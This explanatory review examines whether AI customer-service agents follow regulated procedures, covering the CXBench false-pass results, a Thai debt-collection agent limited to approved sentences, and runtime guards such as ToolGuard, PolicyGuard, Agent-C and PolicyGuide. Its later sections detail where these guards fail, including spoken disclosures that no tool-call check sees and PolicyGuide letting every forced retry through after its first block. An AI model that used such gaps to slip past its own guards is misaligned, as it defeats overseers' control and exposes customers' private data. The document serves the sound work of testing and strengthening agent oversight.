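| qwen3.5-plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash tie for first place when only the outcome is scored, and gpt-5.4 comes fifth. When the score also includes process, gpt-5.4 rises to second and deepseek-v4-flash drops to fifth. With 120 tasks per model, many of these gaps could be due to chance. Only 6 of the 21 pairs of models differ significantly on the combined score.

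A company that compared older and newer models only on outcome would have seen no reason to upgrade. Qwen3.6-plus got the right outcome exactly as often as qwen3.5-plus but passed both checks almost twice as often. Gpt-5.4-mini got the right outcome slightly less often than gpt-4o-mini but passed both checks six times as often.

The domains differ even more than the models do.

| Domain | Right outcome | Passed both checks | False-pass |
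|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% | 88.6% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% | 80.0% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% | 62.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Health care | 13.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |

Health care has the fewest false passes only because the agents rarely got the outcome right. They did so in 19 of 140 runs, and 16 of those 19 failed the process check. In banking, the agents filed the right dispute in almost every run but nearly always missed part of the procedure. A bank that checked only its records would conclude that such an agent was ready to serve customers.

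### What counts as a failure

Breaking a single rule is enough to fail, as in Eliav's test, so the 13.8 percent figure doesn't mean that agents ignored most of their duties. The agents never broke 18 of the 53 fixed rules that the code checks.

Some of the failures don't breach the cited regulations. In the insurance tasks, the agent has to read a summary of the policy before it checks whether the person reporting a claim has authority to do so. Yu and colleagues took this order from a company's workflow and note that the regulations don't explicitly require it. Breaking this rule is at least part of the reason for failure in 47 of the 466 false-passes. Without the rule, qwen3.6-plus would have passed both checks on 24 tasks instead of 18.

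The agent also receives policy instructions but not the full list of checks it will be graded on. Where the instructions were vague about a step, an agent may have failed a check it had little chance of anticipating.

The result also depends heavily on the LLM judge, which was the only part of the grader to flag 329 of the false passes. The judge's verdicts matched a human expert's on 88 percent of the conversations the researchers used to refine it, and replacing it with a newer model barely changed the scores.

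Software engineers turned the regulations into checks. Three of them reviewed every rule and settled disagreements by discussion and voting. People from industry also commented, but there was no independent legal review. Yu and colleagues say that a false-pass isn't a legal finding and that a good score doesn't certify compliance. A bank's lawyers might read some of the 53 rules differently and would probably add others.

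None of the seven agents was among the strongest models of late 2026. The judge, gpt-5.6-sol, is newer than any of the OpenAI models it graded. Since newer versions followed procedure better in both pairs above, today's best models would probably have fewer false passes. It is hard to guess how many fewer from τ²-bench, because GPT-5.4 has a nearly perfect score on its telecom tasks.

### When the agent can submit by itself

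When gpt-5.4 could file cases itself in CXBench, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8 percent (25 runs) to 0.8 percent (1 run). This looks like strong evidence against letting agents file cases themselves.

Most of that drop comes from the scoring. One rule forbids the agent to submit directly, and it stayed in force after the researchers gave the agent tools to do so. When they rescored the runs without the checks on how the agent submitted, the figure rose to 18.3 percent. The remaining difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

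That correction may be too lenient. With only the ban on direct submission removed, 9 of the 120 runs passed. The count reached 22 only after the researchers also removed the other submission checks, including whether the customer had confirmed the draft before the agent filed it. It is reasonable to require that confirmation no matter who files the draft. The published figures don't show how many of the 13 additional runs lacked a real confirmation and how many failed for a technical reason, so a fair correction for direct submission could give any score from 9 to 22.

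Yu and colleagues almost certainly compared the two modes on different sets of conversations, although they write that they used the same recorded conversations and didn't run the agent again. The outcome was right in 64.2 percent of runs in one mode and 67.5 percent in the other, and changing the process checks can't alter an outcome. Using different conversations adds some random variation to the comparison.

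### Fixed duties and changing permissions

CXBench shows that agents skip required steps. This is evidence that they lose track of changing permissions only if the rules they broke depend on something the customer says partway through. Yu and colleagues sort the rules into four categories but don't report how many are of this kind.

| Category | Example | What changes the permission |
|---|---|---|
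| Submission | File the dispute only after the customer confirms the draft | The customer's confirmation |
| Order of steps | Read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority | The agent's own earlier step |
| Required notice | Give the address for written confirmation before asking the customer to confirm the draft | The facts of the case, and then the notice itself |
| Prohibition | Make no unsupported promise about the result | Nothing; it applies at every turn |

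The prohibitions apply throughout the conversation. The first two categories involve permissions that the agent gains during the conversation, but the designer fixed their order in advance, so an agent could follow them as a checklist. Required notices most resemble the triggers in the legal cases, but in the cash machine task the trigger is the customer's opening message, and the bank's requirement for written confirmation never changes.

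The design leaves little room for the harder kind of change, because the simulated customer's private facts stay the same throughout a task. In the cash machine example, the customer has proved their identity before the conversation starts, so the agent never has to deal with a caller who turns out to be the customer's husband. The insurance tasks come closer to testing this, since the agent must check whether the person reporting a claim is authorized to do so.

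A correction can still change what the agent has to do. In one insurance task, gpt-5.4-mini recorded the required notices for a draft, then replaced it with a corrected one, which the customer confirmed and the software filed. The judge objected that the agent hadn't carried the notices over to the new draft. Santos-Grueiro's support ticket had the same flaw, since its approval was for version 7 and the current version was 8.

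Customers in τ²-bench change their requests more often. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) built a system that flags conversations in which the customer's wishes, the records and the policy conflict. In the flagged conversations, the conflict was sometimes present in the first request but more often emerged later, when the agent looked up a record or the customer revised the request. τ²-bench doesn't check most of what happens between those changes and the end of the conversation.

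One benchmark has customers who change course and mostly grades the final state, while the other grades the procedure and keeps the customer's facts fixed. The two could easily be combined. In the cash machine task, the customer could mention, after the agent has read out the transaction, that the card belongs to her mother. The mother's dispute may be valid, so the final record could still be right. The process check would have to grade what the agent disclosed after that, and whether it asked what authority the daughter had.

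## A debt collection voice agent limited to approved sentences

The agents in CXBench wrote their own sentences, so the benchmark needed a language model to judge whether an agent had made a misleading promise. A company can avoid much of that problem by limiting an agent to sentences approved in advance. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues built such an agent for debt collection calls in Thailand.

Thai law broadly resembles Regulation F. In the Office of the Council of State's unofficial translation, the *Debt Collection Act, B.E. 2558* (2015) generally allows a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor to ask only how to contact the debtor. A collector acting for a creditor must give its own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. The act prohibits threats and profanity.

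### Hand-written flows and free-form agents

Companies have traditionally built phone agents from hand-written call flows. A designer lists what a caller might want, known as intents, and sets out the steps that follow from each. A classifier assigns each message to an intent, and ordinary code runs the next step. Compliance staff can read every path before the agent makes any calls.

These flows often fail because callers don't phrase their requests to match predefined intents. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a designer who creates one intent for blocking a card and another for replacing it. A caller who says "I lost my wallet" could mean either. In another example, the agent asks whether the caller is travelling in economy class, and the caller answers "sadly". That means yes, but a classifier that processes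 each message by itself can't recognize it as a yes. Flows also take a lot of work to maintain in debt collection, because every creditor has its own procedure and revises it.

A free-form agent, which writes its own sentences, can handle more of what callers say, but nobody can review those sentences in advance. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice agents on calls about utility bills. Software blocked access to the customer's account until the caller passed an identity check. The agents respected that restriction in 99.0 percent of calls but made the required account changes correctly in only 54.8 percent. The simulated callers often didn't notice the errors, because they could hear "your payment is recorded" but couldn't see whether it was true. More than half of the calls they considered successful failed the benchmark's checks.

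Other designs combine the two approaches. In the system that Bocklisch and colleagues built at the chatbot company Rasa, a language model translates the caller's words into commands, such as setting the amount of a transfer to $55. Fixed code then runs the flow and replies from templates. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (2025) describes a Chinese system that selects replies from a library of scripts its developers drew from 786 collection calls. Unlike Rasa's model, the Thai agent's model also has to work out from a written procedure what to say and which tools to call.

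### One document with four uses

Each client's procedure is a single machine-readable document, which Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues call FlowSpec. A representative document has 15 states, 7 tools, 35 constraints and 57 approved sentences.

A state is a stage of the call. It lists the sentences that suit that stage, the tools the agent must call on reaching it, and the next state for each thing the customer might do. Each tool has conditions. For example, the agent can look up the account only after the person confirms their name, must do so before the state that discloses the balance, and can do so only once per call. Constraints are rules that don't fit into the sequence of states, such as a limit on how often the agent may ask for payment.

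Software derives four things from the document. The account lookup shows how one rule appears in each.

| Derived from the document | How the lookup rule appears |
|---|---|
| The model's instruction | A description of the states that places the lookup before the balance |
| The tool limits | A block on the lookup until the person confirms their name |
| The training examples | Conversations in which the agent makes the lookup at the right point |
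| The tests | A check that the agent called the tools its path required |

Because of this design, a company can't revise the instruction and forget to update the tests. But the tests cover only the 8 of the procedure's 35 constraints that are in a form software can check. The model receives the other 27 as ordinary sentences. Rules on calling hours and call frequency are outside the agent's control.

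### Choosing a sentence by its number

To speak, the agent calls a tool named "reply" with a list of identifiers, each standing for one approved sentence. Other software finds the sentences and fills in details such as the balance from its own records. Suppose Ana Ruiz's collector used this design and its catalogue included these entries:

| Identifier | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 8 | "May I speak to Ana Ruiz, please?" |
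| 23 | "Do you know how I can reach her?" |
| 41 | "Your balance is [amount]. Can you pay today?" |

The agent can't threaten Ruiz or invent a discount, because no approved sentence does either. It can't misstate the balance unless the records are wrong. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls this arrangement "Model Selects, Rules Write" and cites results from a looser version in a program that writes civil protection alerts. When code supplied the official hazard term and the model filled in the rest, subject to checks, 99 percent of 120 alerts contained the term and all the facts word for word. When the same model translated the alerts freely, 45 percent did.

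The agent can still choose the wrong sentence. Handschuh and colleagues describe this as an error of relevance rather than truth, but saying Sentence 41 can be unlawful even when it's true, if Ruiz's brother is holding the phone. The Thai agent chooses from all the sentences available for the conversation, including those that don't suit the current state, so the catalogue alone doesn't prevent an early disclosure. The agent can also put several sentences in one reply, so reviewers would have to consider combinations too, and a catalogue of 57 entries allows 3,192 ordered pairs of different sentences.

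*DuIVRS-2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu phone agent that calls businesses to check details for Baidu Maps. At each turn, it chooses from a shorter list, containing only the replies that a state diagram allows next. In a sample of its conversations, reviewers found no reply outside the permitted set. A version that wrote its own questions produced invented or illogical ones 1.30 percent of the time. But in a separate test, reviewers judged only about 77 percent of the agent's choices correct. In live calls, its task success rate was 83.9 percent, compared with 79.9 percent for the older modular system and 89.6 percent for human callers.

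A shorter list would make it harder for the agent to choose sentence 41 too early, but only if the software had tracked the state of the call correctly. If the software had missed "I'm her brother", it would offer the agent the sentences meant for Ruiz.

Sometimes no approved sentence fits. When DuIVRS-2 fails to choose a valid reply, it repeats its last valid one up to three times. Repeating a question about opening hours is harmless, but repeating a reply on a collection call could be unlawful, for example if the agent had just told Ruiz her balance and she had handed the phone to her brother. A neutral fallback is safer. Parlant's *Canned Responses*, the documentation for another tool for building agents, describes a strict mode that sends a preset message when nothing in the catalogue fits.

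Parlant also lets a designer block a sentence until a tool supplies a fact it contains, such as a transaction number. This prevents false assurances like the ones in the utility calls. A collector could protect sentence 41 in the same way by having the software supply the balance only after Ruiz confirms who she is. The software would still need to detect when someone else takes the phone and then withdraw the balance.

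### Training on varied procedures

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues wanted to train one model that could follow a new client's procedure without further training. Their clients keep customers' data on their own premises, so the agent has to run there, on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and it has about a second to respond at each turn. The researchers therefore chose Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters.

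The researchers began with eight base procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls, such as appointment reminders. They used software to vary these, producing 340 procedures with different tool names, payment-request limits and identity-check rules. They then withheld one whole family (a base procedure and all its variants) for testing, leaving 297 procedures for training. If they had withheld only individual procedures, the model could have trained on near copies of the test procedures.

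Code generated the agent's side of the 2,506 training conversations by following each procedure's states. It also shuffled and renumbered the catalogue for every conversation. Otherwise the model could have learned that 41 always means the balance and ignored the text of the sentences.

### Results

The test had 43 scenarios across four new procedures. Three of the procedures belonged to families included in training, and the fourth belonged to the withheld family.

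| Measure | Related families, before training | Related families, after | Withheld family, before training | Withheld family, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios passed | 7 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 8 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Checks fixed by the procedure | 71% | 100% | 67% | 93% |
| Checks fixed by the conversation | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Required tools called | 42 of 53 | 53 of 53 | 45 of 63 | 60 of 63 |
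| Right outcome recorded | 11 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 11 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Required sentences said | 79 of 86 | 86 of 86 | 67 of 71 | 71 of 71 |

In total, the model passed 15 of the 43 scenarios before training and 40 afterwards, including all 15 it had passed before. A gain this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the same model passed 8 of one set of 21 scenarios in one run and 9 in another.

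An untrained model with 27 billion parameters passed 37 scenarios. Using a larger model therefore worked nearly as well as training a smaller one, so the main reason to train the smaller one is to fit the client's hardware. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the larger model needs about 54 gigabytes for its parameters alone. At 8 bits it would need about 27 gigabytes, which might fit on the client's processor, but the researchers didn't test compressed models.

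The study also doesn't show which part of the training helped. It doesn't compare the model with one trained on unvaried procedures, on fewer conversations or on one client's procedure alone. It also doesn't test a revised version of a procedure from training, which the agent would face whenever a client changed its rules.

### What the two kinds of check measure

The untrained model's low scores on the procedure checks suggest that applying the procedure is the harder part, but these checks covered only whether the agent called the required tools and recorded the right outcome at the end. The untrained model missed 11 tool calls and got 11 outcomes wrong in the related families, and the trained model missed three tool calls and got three outcomes wrong in the withheld family. The matching counts suggest that the agent often failed both checks at once by not calling the tool that records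 the outcome. That leaves a bad record, but it isn't an unlawful disclosure. The untrained model did better on the sentences that the procedure required, which should include the legally required disclosures. It said 146 of 157, or 93 percent.

An agent can also fail a procedure check because it misunderstood the caller. If a customer refuses to pay and the agent takes the refusal as a promise, it will record the wrong outcome. The paper acknowledges that many behaviours depend on both the procedure and the conversation.

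The conversation checks have a gap that matters more for changing permissions. One check tests whether each sentence the agent said was allowed in some state on the call's path, but not whether it was allowed at the turn when the agent said it. Suppose Ruiz's brother answers and she later takes the phone. Sentence 41 is allowed in her part of the call, so an agent that said it to her brother would pass this check. A separate check found no required sentences out of order, which gives some reassurance. Still, a score of 97 to 100 percent doesn't establish that the agent correctly tracked who was listening at every turn.

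If applying the procedure is the harder part, code could apply it instead. The software that generated the training conversations can already work out the required tools from a list of what the customer did. The model could report what the customer did and leave the tool calls to code, as in Rasa's design. The study doesn't compare its agent with such a hybrid.

### Scripted callers

The test callers followed fixed scripts drawn from the procedure's own list of customer events, so none of them did anything the procedure didn't anticipate. Hand-written flows fail mainly because callers do unexpected things, and the test doesn't show whether a trained model handles such behavior better than they do.

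Simulated callers can react to the agent, but they are easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative and less varied than the people, and agents succeeded more often with them.

The Thai test also used text, although the agent is meant for phone calls. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) found that GPT-5 completed 85 percent of a set of customer-service tasks by text. Voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent of the same tasks with clean audio, and 26 to 38 percent with noise, varied accents and interruptions. The voice agents ran on other models, so speech may not explain the whole gap.

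Meyer and colleagues tested agents on utility calls and found that a television in the background cut the completion rate from 38.7 to 8.6 percent. Some agents treated the broadcast as the caller's speech. A catalogue of approved sentences wouldn't prevent this, and an agent could mistake a sentence from the television for a trigger.

### Defects that the tests couldn't detect

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues also audited their procedure documents and the material derived from them, and found 11 defects. The tests had exposed eight of these.

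To see how a test can miss a defect, let h be the conversation so far. Let A(h) be what the agent does next, S(h) what the specification calls for and L(h) what the agent should do. The test and the real requirement are then

test: A(h) = S(h)

requirement: A(h) = L(h)

Wherever S(h) and L(h) differ, an agent that passes the test does the wrong thing. Better training makes it do so more consistently.

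Three procedures recorded a call as a success when the customer stayed silent. The agent learned to do this from its training examples, and the tests missed the error because they also counted a success as the correct result. The tests also missed three procedures that used data fields as scratch space, and a fault that wrote the generator's internal information into a customer-facing field in 441 of 970 recorded calls.

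Tests derived from a specification can still reveal contradictions within it. In one case, the tests required a tool for recording the outcome, but the procedure had none. The tests also caught the most serious defect, a step meant to repair an error that, in about 1 percent of the generated conversations, disclosed the balance to someone whose identity the agent hadn't verified. They probably caught it because the procedure requires verification first. Without that rule, the disclosure could have passed as correct.

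The same weakness affects any test whose answer key nobody checks independently. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an example while using τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring code put the reference solution into the database and left it there, so when Chen's own software scored the conversation afterwards, it credited that solution to the agent. Replaying the agents' tool calls on a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3 to 65.5 percent and changed which agent came first.

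The Thai tests could miss a legal simplification in the same way. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues summarise the law as forbidding disclosure to anyone but the debtor. But in the Office of the Council of State's translation, the ban has an exception for the debtor's husband, wife, parents and descendants. If one of them asks why the collector is calling, the collector may disclose what is necessary and appropriate. If a procedure left out this exception, the agent would refuse to answer Ruiz's mother, and the tests would count every refusal as correct.

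To find errors like this, a lawyer could write test calls directly from the Act without looking at the specification. Engineers could also plant errors and check whether the tests detect them, as Chen did with scoring software. If they changed a FlowSpec document so that silence counted as a success, then regenerated the training examples and tests from it, the agent would learn the error and still pass the tests.

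## Guards that check an action before it takes effect

Tests like the ones derived from the Thai collection agent's procedure documents find errors before an agent takes any calls, while a guard works during the call. The Thai agent already has a simple guard in its software, which blocks the account lookup until the person on the line confirms their name.

Most guards check tool calls, in five steps:

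1. The agent writes a tool call, such as a request for the balance on Ana Ruiz's card account.
2. The surrounding software passes the call to the guard instead of running it.
3. The guard compares the call with the policy.
4. If the call complies, the software runs it. Otherwise, the agent receives a message in place of the result.
5. The agent continues, with that message in its context window.

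The message in step 4 can matter as much as the block. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent may keep repeating blocked calls and never finish its task if the guard doesn't suggest a compliant next step. The designs below differ mainly in what information the guard has at step 3.

### Policy compiled into code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a guard made of ordinary code. In advance, a language model sorts the sentences of a company's policy by the tool they govern and writes examples of calls that obey or break each rule. A model then turns these examples into tests and writes a Python function for each rule, revising the function until it passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. One function might check that an airline booking has no more than five passengers.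 During a conversation, each tool's functions run just before the tool does.

The translation into code loses some of the policy. On the researchers' 61 handwritten tests, the best guards passed an average of 82 percent when people had sorted the policy and 75 percent when a model had sorted it.

The researchers tested ToolGuard on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent's success rate on a single attempt rose from 45.0 to 68.5 percent, and the share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7 to 50.0 percent. Prompting the agent to reconsider the policy before each action raised that share only to 27.3 percent. Because all 22 tasks involved a forbidden request, the test didn't measure how often the guard blocks legitimate requests.

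In a later test by Kang and colleagues, ToolGuard caused Claude Sonnet 4.6 to fail many legitimate tasks. Across three agents, it blocked between 71 and 79 percent of attempted changes to records. One reason is that the guards didn't receive the chat history, which Zwerdling and colleagues list among a guard's inputs. Of the 43 requirements that Kang and colleagues counted in the airline policy, 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier tool result. Even with the history, code would have to recognise consent in ordinary language, and a search for "yes" would miss "go ahead, then".

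Kang and colleagues also proved how much a guard loses without the history. Let A be the proposed call, H the history, and p the probability that the call complies given both. If a guard has to score the call from A alone, its smallest possible average squared error is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose a collector's agent makes the same balance lookup in two calls, once after Ruiz confirms her identity and once after her brother identifies himself. With the history, p is 1 in the first call and 0 in the second, so the first term is zero. Without it, the best available score is ½ for both calls, and the second term is ¼. Any guard that must answer yes or no without the history will be wrong in one of the two calls.

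### A second model that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard uses a second language model in place of the code. Before any tool call that would change a record, this model receives the proposed call, the written policy, the conversation and a checklist for the tool. For a booking, the checklist covers whether the agent offered insurance and whether the customer agreed after hearing the full details. The model marks each item as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a short message about what is missing.

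The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts. The guard in the last column ran on the same model as the agent.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of PolicyGuard's gain came from refusals. With the guard, all three agents got all 24 refusal tasks right. The number of action tasks they completed rose from 13 to 15 for Sonnet and stayed the same for GPT 5.4 and Gemini. The guard also needed access to the conversation. When tested with a version of the guard that had no checklist, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 26 percent of its attempts at the action tasks if the guard had the conversation, and failed all 104 if it didn't.

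On the action tasks, PolicyGuard blocked 95 of the 233 changes that GPT 5.4 attempted (41 percent), while ToolGuard blocked 161 of 219 (74 percent). Many of PolicyGuard's blocks were probably correct, since an agent that tries to book before asking for confirmation should be stopped, but others were clearly wrong. When one customer said, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", PolicyGuard rejected the confirmation because it wasn't the single word "yes". Gemini completed that task in all four attempts without the guard, but only once with it.

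Some of this strictness comes from the checklist. Kang and colleagues compared its 48 items with the policy and found that five were stricter. The guard added about one cent to the cost of a conversation with GPT 5.4.

### Rules about the order of events

A designer can also write the rules directly in a formal language. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. For example, before the agent transfers money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to approve the transfer.

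Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control household robots and drive cars, but not on conversations. With hand-written rules, the robot agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Checking a rule took less than three milliseconds on average.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rules about the sequence of actions, such as identifying customers before opening their orders. Its system, Agent-C, keeps a trace of tool calls, results and relevant facts from the database. When the agent writes a new call, Agent-C checks whether the trace would still obey the rules with that call added. It does this with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C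 has the model write a different one. The rule about customer orders also requires that the order belong to the customer the agent identified.

On τ-bench, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the formal rules from 77.4 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks it completed within policy from 71.8 to 75.2 percent. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and task completion within policy from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Compliance is perfect because the software never runs a call that breaks a formal rule. This guarantee doesn't cover rules that the designer left out or wrote incorrectly.

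Temporal logic, a branch of logic with operators for "always", "until" and similar relations in time, can express such rules compactly. MENTOR's example is a company travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking:

¬booking W check

W stands for "weak until": no booking may occur until a check does, and if no check ever occurs, no booking may either. The obvious equivalent for a collection call is

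¬balance W confirmed

where "balance" means that the agent discloses the balance and "confirmed" means that Ruiz confirms who she is. But this rule isn't good enough. Once Ruiz has confirmed, it permits disclosure for the rest of the call, even if she hands the phone to her brother. A permission that can close again needs a rule about what has happened since it opened. At every turn,

balance → (¬handover S confirmed)

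S stands for "since". The agent may disclose the balance only if Ruiz has confirmed who she is and nobody else has taken the phone since then.

MENTOR generates its rules from the manual. One model translates the text into logic, another writes sample runs and labels them as compliant or not, and software checks for disagreements between the logic and the labels. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't prove the rules are complete. During a task, a model converts tool results written in ordinary language into events that the rules can use, and the guard suggests calls that would move the task forward. In tests across eight domains, small open models with the guard were more compliant than commercial models without it.

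Rules that aren't specific to a task can cause many false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs through a monitor that checks temporal rules. Its generic rules fired on 29.3 percent of the harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) argues that a sequence of actions can also break a policy even when each action passes its own check. Regulation F's presumption about seven calls in seven days is an example, since no single call is excessive. The guard therefore needs to keep a running count of actions as well as a record of their order.

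### Guiding the whole procedure

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) moves the check earlier, to before the agent replies. A language model first compiles the policy into a graph whose nodes are the steps of the procedure. After each customer message, a second model works through the graph from the last recorded position and stops at the first step the agent hasn't completed. The agent then receives an instruction to do that step. Ordinary code stores the position and the list of changes the agent may currently make.

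The table shows the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts.

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Telecom is the only domain where PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard is too large to attribute to chance. More than half of the telecom requirements fix the order of steps, compared with under 5 percent in the other two domains. Many repairs also take place on the customer's phone, so the agent may never make a tool call that PolicyGuard could check.

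The researchers also wrote a process check for 160 telecom runs. PolicyGuide reached the right outcome in 142 runs and followed the full procedure in 90 of them. PolicyGuard reached the right outcome in more runs than the unguarded agent (88 against 79) but followed the procedure in fewer (21 against 28).

PolicyGuide intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message and lets further attempts through until the customer speaks again. When the researchers forced an immediate retry in 13 saved conversations, all 13 retries succeeded.

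### The brother asks for the balance

Suppose Ruiz's brother answers the phone and says who he is. He gives her home number at the second turn and asks which company is calling at the third. At the fourth he asks, "So what does she owe?", and the agent is about to tell him. The agent may need to look up the balance first, or the software may have loaded the account when the call began.

| Guard | If the agent has to look up the balance | If the balance is already in its context |
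|---|---|---|
| ToolGuard, without the conversation | Passes the lookup, since the account number is valid | Doesn't run |
| Agent-C, with a rule that an identity check comes first | Blocks the lookup, since the trace contains no such check | Doesn't run |
| PolicyGuard | Doesn't run, since a lookup changes no record | Doesn't run |
| PolicyGuide | Runs before the reply and can tell the agent not to disclose | The same |

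PolicyGuard could stop the lookup, because "I'm her brother" is in the conversation, but it doesn't check lookups. A collector could fix that by adding them to the list of calls it checks. Agent-C can stop the lookup without access to the brother's words, because its rule depends only on whether anyone has passed an identity check. But if Ruiz had passed one and then handed him the phone, the trace would contain a valid check and Agent-C would allow the lookup. A guard would need access to the conversation to catch that.

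When the balance is already in the agent's context, the violation consists only of speech. The agent says a number, no tool call occurs, and a guard on tool calls never runs. Kang and colleagues' paper on PolicyGuide proves a general version of this point. Let D be the set of all the ways in which a conversation that has complied so far could first break the policy, and let C be those that the guard gets to check in advance. Even a guard that never makes a mistake can guarantee compliance only if

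C = D

For a guard on tool calls, C contains no spoken disclosures. Checking the next tool call would be too late, because the brother would already have heard the balance.

PolicyGuide's C is larger but still incomplete. PolicyGuide runs once per customer message, so it can miss something the agent says later in the same turn, after a tool returns a result. It also intercepts only tool calls, so it can advise the agent about what to say but can't block a message.

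One remedy is to turn speech into a tool call. The Thai agent does this when it chooses approved sentences by number, so Agent-C's method could require an identity check before the agent says the sentence that contains the balance. For an agent that writes its own sentences, the guard would have to read each reply before the caller hears it. A related system, TemporalGuard, treats the conversation as the trace. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, TemporalGuard converts messages into logical statements and checks them against rules about the past. It could apply the "since" rule above if it recognised both the handover and the disclosure.

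A guard for regulated calls would also need a different rule about evidence. PolicyGuide takes a customer's word for their own choices and consent, but it accepts other facts only when a tool result confirms them. This protects an airline from customers who claim that a supervisor has already approved a refund. But no tool can confirm that the man on the phone is Ruiz's brother, so a guard that applied the rule literally might disregard what he said. A collector should accept a speaker's word when it removes a permission, and ask for evidence only when the claim would grant one.

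### State in code or in the model's reading

These designs differ in whether software stores the permission state or a model works it out from the conversation each time. PolicyGuard's model works it out at every check. Agent-C computes it in code from the trace. In PolicyGuide, a model judges whether each step is complete, and code stores the result.

Suppose the agent makes ten replies after the brother says who he is, and a model that rereads the conversation has a 2 percent chance of missing his remark each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

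1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

If the model reads the remark once and code stores the result, only 2 percent of calls go wrong, but in those calls the state is wrong for all ten replies. The average number of wrong checks per call is 0.2 whether the model reads the remark once or again before each reply. Since a single disclosure is enough to break the law, it's better to concentrate the errors in fewer calls. The advantage shrinks if the model tends to misread the same phrase every time. A stored error also lasts until something corrects it, so the model should be able to propose corrections.

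The best evidence on this choice comes from simpler versions of PolicyGuide. On 40 telecom tasks, the unguarded agent completed 25.0 percent of them in all four attempts. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt, with no outside check, raised this to 32.5 percent. An outside model that worked from the plain policy text reached 35.0 percent, and the full system reached 67.5 percent. In retail, giving the agent the graph lowered its score from 57.5 to 35.0 percent. So when the agent had to track its own place in the graph, the graph helped little in telecom and hurt in retail.

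None of these versions changes only where the state is stored. The plain-policy version had no graph, so it had no position to store. The results support using an explicit procedure together with a stored position, but they don't show how much each contributes.

Code can't replace the model entirely, because most of the facts in a collection call come from what people say. In the earlier equations, code can apply the rules R, but the update U still requires a model to interpret statements like "I'm her brother".

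### A guard that makes the agent's mistake

If the agent misunderstands the caller, a guard that runs on the same model may make the same mistake, but the evidence suggests that a separate check still helps. GPT 5.4 completed 46 percent of the airline tasks in all four attempts without a review, 50 percent when it reviewed its own proposed changes, and 58 percent with PolicyGuard. Self-review and PolicyGuard used the same model, policy and checklist, so the difference between them came from how the review was set up.

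PolicyGuard sometimes repeated the agent's errors. In one case, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held enough money to cover a fare difference, and the airline's system then rejected the payment. Kang and colleagues suggest making the guard cite a record for such claims or look them up itself. That works for a gift card's balance but not for the brother's identity, because his own words are the only evidence of it.

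Customers who lie about their eligibility are a harder test. When simulated customers did this, 20.0 percent of attacks succeeded against the unguarded agent, 12.5 percent with PolicyGuard, and 8.7 percent with PolicyGuide.

Written rules avoid misreading the conversation, but many policies are hard to write as rules. When Wang and colleagues had a model write AgentSpec rules from a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, the rules banned all pouring, including watering a plant. ToolGuard sets aside any rule that it can't check from the available information, which would probably include HIPAA rules that depend on "professional judgment."

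Kang and colleagues reply that whoever compiles a policy into code still has to interpret it. PolicyGuard therefore gives the model the original text at every check. The reply is fair, but a lawyer can review a rule written in code once, before the agent takes any calls, whereas a model may interpret the same sentence differently in each conversation.

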